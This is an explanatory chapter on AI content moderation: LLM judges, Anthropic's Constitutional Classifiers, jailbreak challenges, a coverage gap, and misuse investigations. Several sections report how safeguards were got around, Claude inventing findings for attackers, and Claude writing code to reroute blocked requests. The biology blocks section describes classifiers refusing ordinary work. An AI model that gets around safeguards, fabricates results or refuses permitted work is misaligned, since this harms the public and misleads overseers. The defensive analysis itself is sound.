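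A simple program could catch this error by searching the post for every phrase quoted in the rationale. It would not catch a false paraphrase, such as "the user threatens to stab Dana", or a misreading of the rule.

### Judging 4,000 posts from Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They then gave the models the policy. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the prompt also included rules from Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

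The table compares two of the models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people. Each cell gives precision and then detection rate.

| Posts (1,000 in each set) | Unsafe | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55%, 67% | 31%, 58% | 100%, 12% |
| Unlabelled but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 80%, 87% | 72%, 86% | none flagged |
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 88%, 97% | 87%, 98% | 83%, 100% |

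The models caught far more of the unsafe random posts than Bluesky did, but many of their flags were wrong. The figures imply that Gemini flagged roughly 1.5% of the safe random posts and GPT-5.6 roughly 3.5%. Because so few random posts were unsafe, these false flags made up nearly half of Gemini's flags and more than two-thirds of GPT-5.6's. These numbers are rough, since the random set contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts. Bluesky's perfect precision is also based on only a handful of flags.

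The last 1,000 posts came from verified organisations, such as news outlets, scientific bodies and charities, and the annotators judged them all safe. With the full policy, Gemini and GPT-5.6 flagged none of them. This is encouraging because news outlets often write about wars and crimes, but the researchers did not select posts on dangerous subjects. Llama Guard 4, a Meta model specially trained to recognise a fixed list of harms, flagged 15% of the posts under its own rules and 4.5% under Bluesky's. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from flagged 2%, so special training for safety does not guarantee fewer false alarms.

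When the policy in the prompt gave only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Majumdar and colleagues also report that 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same whichever version of the policy a model received. Both findings can be true because a model that flags few posts can halve its flags by changing a small share of its verdicts.

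Some disagreements between models had no clear right answer. The two annotators agreed well on the posts overall, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But their kappa was only 0.27 when they chose which of two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the annotators preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions, and neither had to invent anything to reach its verdict.

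### New definitions that change the reasons but not the verdict

Slurs are hard for a written policy to handle because members of the targeted group sometimes use them with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had annotated each post. The systems, all now old, included four general-purpose models and four built for moderation.

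None of the systems reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The task is hard partly because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post may not reveal. As with essays, whether words are acceptable can depend on who wrote them.

Chance and Chang also added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A developer who rewrites a policy and then reads a few justifications could therefore be misled, because the new wording may appear there while the decisions stay much the same. To find out whether the change worked, the developer has to compare decisions on labelled examples before and after it.

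Chance and Chang cite earlier studies in which capitalisation and punctuation in a prompt affected a model's performance. A company should therefore also test changes to a policy's formatting before using them.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. If a model flagged a post because of its dialect but cited an insult that the post does contain, the rationale would be unfaithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models relied on a hint to answer a question and left it out of their reasoning.

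*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) is the most direct test in moderation of whether reasoning improves accuracy. Na trained two copies of a small Llama model on about 127,000 examples, each with a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. One copy learned to write the reasoning before the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The first had an average F1 score of 81.35% across public tests and the second 81.42%, so learning to reason did not make the judge more accurate.

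Na then had a reasoning judge write new reasoning for the same items, and the final verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. In a similar experiment, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that new reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text. Both conclude that the verdict is largely fixed before the judge writes any reasons.

Stable verdicts are weak evidence that a judge's reasoning doesn't affect its verdict. A person who worked through the same sum five times would also get the same answer nearly every time, even though the answer depended on the working. A better test would be to replace the judge's reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

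Na's second piece of evidence does not have this problem. A simple program estimated the coming verdict from the model's internal activity, and the program's confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. This suggests that the reasoning added little. But the judges in Na's study had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may make more use of their reasoning.

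Given the results on repeated judging, a platform that handles an appeal by running the same judge again will nearly always get the same verdict, even when the first one was wrong.

Reasoning also made it harder to catch harmful content while keeping false alarms low. When Na set the thresholds to allow a 1% false positive rate, a small classifier that gave no reasons caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning judge caught 10.1%. The judge's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so it ranked borderline items poorly.

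A judge's reasons sometimes contradict its verdict. Wang and colleagues describe judges that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that argue a request is harmless and then block it. Verdicts also tended to be less accurate on items with less consistent reasoning. A platform could therefore send contradictory cases to a human reviewer.

Judges may give unfaithful reasons partly because of how developers make their training data. To train a judge, Wang and colleagues gave a second model the correct verdict and asked it to write a rationale leading to it. They discarded rationales that misapplied the policy or did not support the verdict, and trained the judge to improve the link between its reasoning and its decisions. The training made the judge more consistent, according to a scoring method that relied on automated evaluators. But a rationale written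 to fit a known verdict shows one way to argue for it, and the judge may reach the verdict differently.

### Whether a false rationale persuades people

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how wrong advice affects people who report illegal posts. They showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to choose the German law that each illegal post broke, such as the laws against hate speech or incitement.

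One group of 150 people saw a single suggested law with a short rationale. The suggestion was right for one post and wrong for the other. They chose the correct law 86.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46.0% of the time when it was wrong. Another 150 people saw arguments for and against several laws, with no law selected in advance. They chose correctly 82.0% of the time when the AI's arguments favoured the correct law and 74.0% of the time when they favoured a wrong one. A third group had no AI help.

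Showing arguments on both sides prevented many errors and took only slightly longer. When the AI was right, the median decision took about 236 seconds with both sides shown and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. The most damaging suggestions were plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that was really hate speech.

The study does not show how much of the harm came from the rationale, because no group saw a wrong suggestion without one. The highlighted answer may have misled people by itself. The participants were members of the public, and professional moderators might do better.

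Studies outside moderation have reached different conclusions about explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, although visible inconsistencies reduced this effect. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were and found that rationales written by a model shifted them.

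By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could open two passages of evidence about each claim and often used them to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

Access to evidence may explain some of the difference, but Sekwenz and colleagues' participants could see the posts and still made many mistakes. They had to decide which law applied, and someone who doesn't know the law can't settle that by rereading the post. A rationale that describes the post accurately but misapplies the rule is therefore probably more dangerous than one with an invented quotation.

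### The case for using judges

A judge's main advantage is that a company can change its policy quickly. OpenAI often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier. Smaller developers can also use policies written by others. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-written rules for use with gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who has no labelled examples of a new kind of abuse can start with a written description of it.

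Some classifiers now offer part of this flexibility. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that receives the task and the meaning of each label as part of its input. A developer can choose among the tasks and labels it supports without retraining it. Its F1 scores are competitive with those of judges 23 to 90 times larger, but it doesn't give reasons for its decisions.

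Because a judge follows written instructions, it may also follow instructions in the content it reviews. OpenAI tested its judge as a chatbot, a use it does not recommend, and found that the judge tended to be worse than the original gpt-oss models at following the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. A company should therefore test a judge on content written to manipulate it as well as on ordinary posts.

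The other advantage is that people can check a stated reason. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer judge with an optional reasoning mode that cites the categories the content violates, so an operator can review the decision. Na suggests using a fast classifier for every item and producing a rationale only when someone asks for one.

A rationale produced that way would come after the verdict, so it would not be faithful, but it could still be useful in an appeal. The member who threatened Dana needs to know which words broke which rule, and can contest that whether or not those words determined the verdict. But a developer trying to learn why the judge keeps flagging harmless posts needs a faithful explanation, because a rationale written afterwards could point to the wrong cause.

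## Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models write many of the examples that the classifiers learn from, but the finished classifiers return only scores, so unlike a language-model judge, they cannot misquote a user. A model may still invent things while writing the training examples, and those inventions could lead to wrong scores.

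### How Anthropic builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or dispersing certain tightly controlled chemicals, but allows school chemistry, household products and the chemistry of cooking. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

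The "harmless" list also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals. These fall outside the classifier's single task, so flagging them would count as an error.

In the second step, a language model trained to answer any request writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers then use software to create more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They also add harmless text from contractors.

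The third step is to train two classifiers on the labelled examples, both built from a small language model. One checks the user's request and outputs a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The other checks the chatbot's answer as the chatbot produces it. It outputs a new score after each token instead of text, and the system cuts off the answer if the score passes a threshold. In training, every token gets the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to estimate from the first few sentences whether the rest will be harmful.

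Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within set limits, much as Jabarian and Imas recommend for detectors of AI writing. They also compared the classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model prompted to act as a judge. They tried the judge with no examples, with 32 examples, and with written reasoning. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any version of the judge, added fewer refusals, and cost less to run.

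### What happens if the generated examples are wrong

If the model invents a wrong temperature for a chemical reaction while writing a forbidden answer, the hallucination is probably harmless. The training example now contains a false detail, but its label is still right because the text is still an attempt to explain how to make a weapon. The classifier has to learn what such text looks like, whether or not the recipe works.

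A wrong label is worse. If the model drifts off topic and writes an ordinary textbook passage instead of a forbidden answer, the passage still gets the label "harmful", and the classifier learns to flag textbook material. Sharma and colleagues report that even models trained to answer everything sometimes refuse or write something irrelevant, and that such examples can make the classifier worse. For the improved version, they also dropped an entire set of model-generated attacks and supposedly harmless requests, because the harmless ones were so close to the forbidden categories that the labels were unreliable.

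The researchers also trained a classifier without the examples generated from the "harmless" list, though they kept the contractors' harmless text. Including the generated examples improved detection of attacks by over 40%. A classifier trained without innocent questions about dangerous-sounding subjects gives such questions high scores. The researchers then have to raise the threshold to let these questions through, which also lets some attacks through.

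Testing with generated material can hide these errors. If one language model writes the training examples and a similar model writes and grades the test, both may get the same thing wrong. In a public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025, Claude decided whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic checked this grading and found that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Although that error is small, human attackers and real conversations are still a better test of the classifier, since neither comes from the process that produced the training data.

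### Results of the 2025 version

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was impractical to use.

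The improved version had far fewer false alarms. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

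The 86% figure is higher than a typical attacker's success rate because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. About 14% of a sample of the human participants' prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers, and the prototype classifiers reduced that to 0.5%.

The synthetic test also did not measure how long the system would withstand determined attackers. In the public challenge, 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours and each got past at least one of eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could see from the grader when an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions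 to find out.

The classifiers raised refusals only slightly on average, but much more for chemists. Sharma and colleagues tested them on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, the easier set, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry with an earlier chatbot, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered, about nine times the rise in refusals for users in general. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones did not understand the chemistry well enough.

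### A cheap check on everything and a better check on a few

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned system from January 2026. The old system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This more than halved the rate of successful attacks but needed 50% more computing power than the old classifiers.

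They recovered the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks everything and passes suspicious items to a more expensive one. The cheap detector is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

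p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final decision combines the probe's and classifier's scores (before conversion to probabilities), with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively.

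Combining the probe with a separate classifier works well because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one often catches what the other misses. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers, but this matters less in a cascade, where the probe can't refuse requests alone.

The table compares the versions on the same measures. The third column counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

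| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First cascade, without a probe | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the single classifier that reads both sides. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

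Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from different set-ups. The 0.38% came from the 5,000 conversations in 2025. The table gives 0.073% for the older design on live traffic, which makes the fall about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The main improvements were in cost and resistance to attack.

The evidence that the classifiers resist jailbreaks is good but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers achieved one serious breach of the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The breach rate is very uncertain, since a second breach would have doubled it. Experts outside the prize programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

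Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have attacked various versions of the system, but Anthropic ran the prize programmes, and its models graded the answers. Outsiders can send the system harmless questions and count the refusals, but only Anthropic has the traffic needed to measure how often it refuses real users.

### What 0.05% means for a million exchanges

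The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long "shadow" deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real traffic without controlling what users receive. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. At these rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The other 54,500 escalated exchanges would go ahead as normal, so the probe's many false alarms would use some computing power but would not block anyone.

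Nobody knows how many of the 500 refusals would be correct. If 10 of the million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught 95% of them, it would make 9.5 correct refusals on average and about 490 wrong ones, for a precision of about 2%. The table shows how precision changes if dangerous exchanges are more common while the refusal and detection rates stay the same.

| Dangerous exchanges per million | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Precision | False positive rate |
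|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 490.5 | 2% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 19% | 0.041% |
| 400 | 380 | 120 | 76% | 0.012% |

The refusal rate is 0.05% in every row, but the false positive rate varies because some refusals are correct:

refusal rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When misuse is very rare, the first term is tiny, so the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. When misuse is more common, the refusal rate overestimates the false positive rate. To find the true false positive rate, reviewers would have to label a sample of refused exchanges, and they would disagree about some, such as a student's detailed question about how a nerve agent affects the body. Anthropic's web page describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused.

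A precision of 2% can be acceptable for blocking answers. In the first row of the table, each correct refusal comes with about 52 wrong ones, so blocking is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous answer prevents more than 52 times the harm that one wrong refusal causes. A wrong refusal usually delays someone by a few minutes while they rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas an answer that helped someone make a chemical weapon could kill many people.

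The same 2% could not justify banning users or calling the police, because about 49 out of 50 accusations would be wrong and an innocent person could not undo the harm by rephrasing a question.

### Blocked biologists and security workers

Refusals can also be very frequent in one profession even when the average is 0.05%, as the chemistry results suggest. This became a public issue in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions than Sonnet 4.5 had. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened every prompt for questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or the engineering of AI models. The system either refused flagged prompts or gave them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

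Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the classifiers flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. In bug reports, one user said that Fable 5 would not help edit a résumé for an application security architect, and another asked Anthropic to allow its use for laboratory management software, according to the news article *It blocked us at 'hello'*. These complaints show that false positives happened, but not how often, because people seldom report that a chatbot answered their question.

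The restrictions also affected testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score for Fable 5 could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. It decided that frustrating biologists for a while was better than risking a catastrophe, and the block let it release the model to everyone else. When the classifier flagged a harmless question about cancer, it was therefore largely doing what the policy required. Whether such a flag counts as an error depends on whether it is judged by the rule or by the rule's purpose, as with AI detection at universities that ban AI editing.

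Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic relaxed the policy in August 2026, reducing biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic evidently no longer thought that most of the earlier blocks were justified. It continued to bar work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, so a virologist developing a vaccine could still be blocked. A classifier has only the text of the question, and someone planning an attack might ask the same thing.

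False positives have continued. According to an Anthropic help page that covers the newer Fable 5.2, classifiers still check every request, and the company is working towards "fewer false positives than there are today". A weaker model still answers most blocked requests, which makes a false positive less disruptive, provided the user knows about the switch.

Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with building competing AI models. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden restrictions make classifier errors especially hard to measure, because a user who gets a poor answer may blame the model and never report the error.

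### 133 million exchanges without the biology classifiers

In a *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

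The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so no reviewer received a warning. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of these companies had no screening that would have stopped a person seeking a weapon. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these companies.

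This failure happened because exchanges bypassed the classifiers, not because the classifiers were inaccurate. A system that catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges it checks, but doesn't check a fifth of them, has an overall detection rate of 76%. The detection rate for the contractors' traffic was zero. None of the earlier tests could have revealed the problem, because they measured only how the classifiers performed on exchanges that reached them.

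Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people sent on these platforms during that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate testing. The small number remaining is reassuring, but the model's detection rate on this material is unknown, so there could have been little misuse or the model could have missed some.

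An earlier bug, in the 2025 prototype test, let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant wrongly appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. In another incident covered by the *Risk Report*, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

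The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying thing about the 133 million exchanges is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers did not cover. To find such a route, Anthropic would have to send test messages through every product and internal tool, using harmless messages designed to trigger a flag, and check that the flag appears. More attempts to fool the classifiers would not find it.

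## How companies find abusive accounts and report them

Classifiers that block dangerous requests judge one exchange at a time, so they can miss abuse that shows up only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian attackers who used Claude to build spying software. Claude refused nine in ten of their openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable when the attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

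To find abuse like this, AI companies look at whole accounts and groups of accounts. Automated tools flag suspicious activity, a language model may summarise the conversations, and a human investigator reads some of them. The company can then ban the accounts, and it sometimes tells the authorities.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations. It works in four steps:

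1. A small language model writes a short summary of what the user wanted from each conversation.
2. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the embeddings into groups.
3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The model arranges the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

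The sorting uses a standard method called k-means. The software picks *k* central points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each central point to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres:

total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary *i* and cᵢ is the centre of its group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

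When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts and removes descriptions that contain private information. In safety investigations, it applies neither protection, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that judged each conversation separately would have had no reason to flag it. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and banned them.

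Clio is much less useful for finding a lone offender. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it only identifies patterns across many conversations and could miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't establish what a user intends to do.

### How a summary can mislead an investigator

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on ordinary conversations and on concerning ones. For the first two rows of the table, people checked real conversations and groups. For the last row, Claude generated about 19,500 conversations of each kind on known topics, and the researchers measured how often Clio put them in the right category.

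| Check | Ordinary | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries (100 conversations of each kind) | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate group titles (100 ordinary groups, 83 concerning) | 99% | 96% |
| Generated conversations in the right category | 94% | 84% |

Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time in the last test. Tamkin and colleagues think the score was lower on concerning conversations partly because Claude was reluctant to write them, which made the test material worse. Some of the categories also overlapped. These models are old, so the figures may understate what Clio could do today.

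The tests measure whether Clio identifies the subject of a conversation, which is easier than identifying misuse. Clio could put a novelist's questions about making drugs in the right category even though the novelist has done nothing wrong.

The most common fault in the summaries was that, when a long conversation covered several topics, they sometimes left some out and usually kept the most harmful one. Suppose a pharmacology student spends an hour revising with Claude and asks one question about a fatal dose for a crime story. A summary that mentions only the fatal dose is true but makes the student look dangerous. If the summary also says the student wants to poison a flatmate the conversation never mentions, that claim is a hallucination.

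Either summary could place the student in a group of people asking about poisoning. The model that names the group receives only summaries, so it can't correct the mistake, and an analyst may take the group's name as further evidence against the student. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group, or about 30 in 1,000, did not clearly belong there.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not take automatic action based only on Clio's groups. Its staff review the conversations first, so they may catch a misleading summary. But human review is better at correcting false positives than false negatives, because an investigator may never open a conversation if its summary leaves out the harmful part.

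Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Claude's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but this method can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make.

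### Research that could have supported biological weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could have led to vaccines or medicines.

| Subject | How Claude responded |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
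| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off stronger models, but two weaker ones helped for several weeks |
| Genes that help poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms that could yield painkillers or paralysing agents | Claude helped, largely without interruption |
| Redesigned toxins | Claude helped, largely without interruption |

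The ABC News headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) fits the first grant application, but Claude gave at least some help in all five cases. Anthropic says its classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because the classifier was meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked the grant application. Reviewers noticed that a military research institute was due to carry out the work, and investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that did not retain the content.

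Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to other companies' models, which were more willing to answer. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting after the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The ban did not stop the research and may have made the research harder for Anthropic to see.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such an affiliation is a reason to look more closely, but these results suggest that most of the work flagged this way will be innocent.

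Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, which is easier to establish than a scientist's purpose. The bans are therefore not evidence that Anthropic had proved misuse.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and some details of the organisms and methods, saying that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but without those details independent biologists can't judge how dangerous the work was or how much Claude contributed. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments and affected AI companies, who may be able to check them.

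The cyberattack cases are easier to check because Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names that security companies can compare with their own records. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described one group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts linked to romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Gizmodo's earlier *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that the company had caught more than 40 networks since February 2024. These figures include only the cases OpenAI caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

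### Hallucination as an obstacle to attackers

Hallucination can also hinder misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

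The 2026 cases suggest that this obstacle is shrinking in practice, because attackers now automate much of the checking. One Russian-speaking group used software to retest whether the AI's findings gave working access. A Chinese-speaking group told its AI agents to provide evidence for the weaknesses they reported, and ran attack code against copies of the target product until the code worked. A French-speaking attacker had agents check findings from different AI models.

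These cases don't show whether Claude now invents fewer results. Anthropic also chose them because they were notable, so they may overrepresent attackers who solved the problem. But a false claim about a password does little to hinder an attack if a program can try the password and discard it within seconds.

Checking a model's output is harder outside software, where a failed test can cost much more than a failed login. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, with one copy reviewing code written by another. Its test launch apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic does not attribute the failure to a hallucination.

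Investigators who use AI often have no automatic test that would reject a false finding the way a login system rejects a wrong password. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. If Claude had invented a connection between two accounts, a person would have had to check the records to discover the error.

### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts the company banned in the first half of 2026. The table compares this number with figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from Anthropic, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign about people losing access to their accounts.

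| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic reversed about 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some of those appeals.

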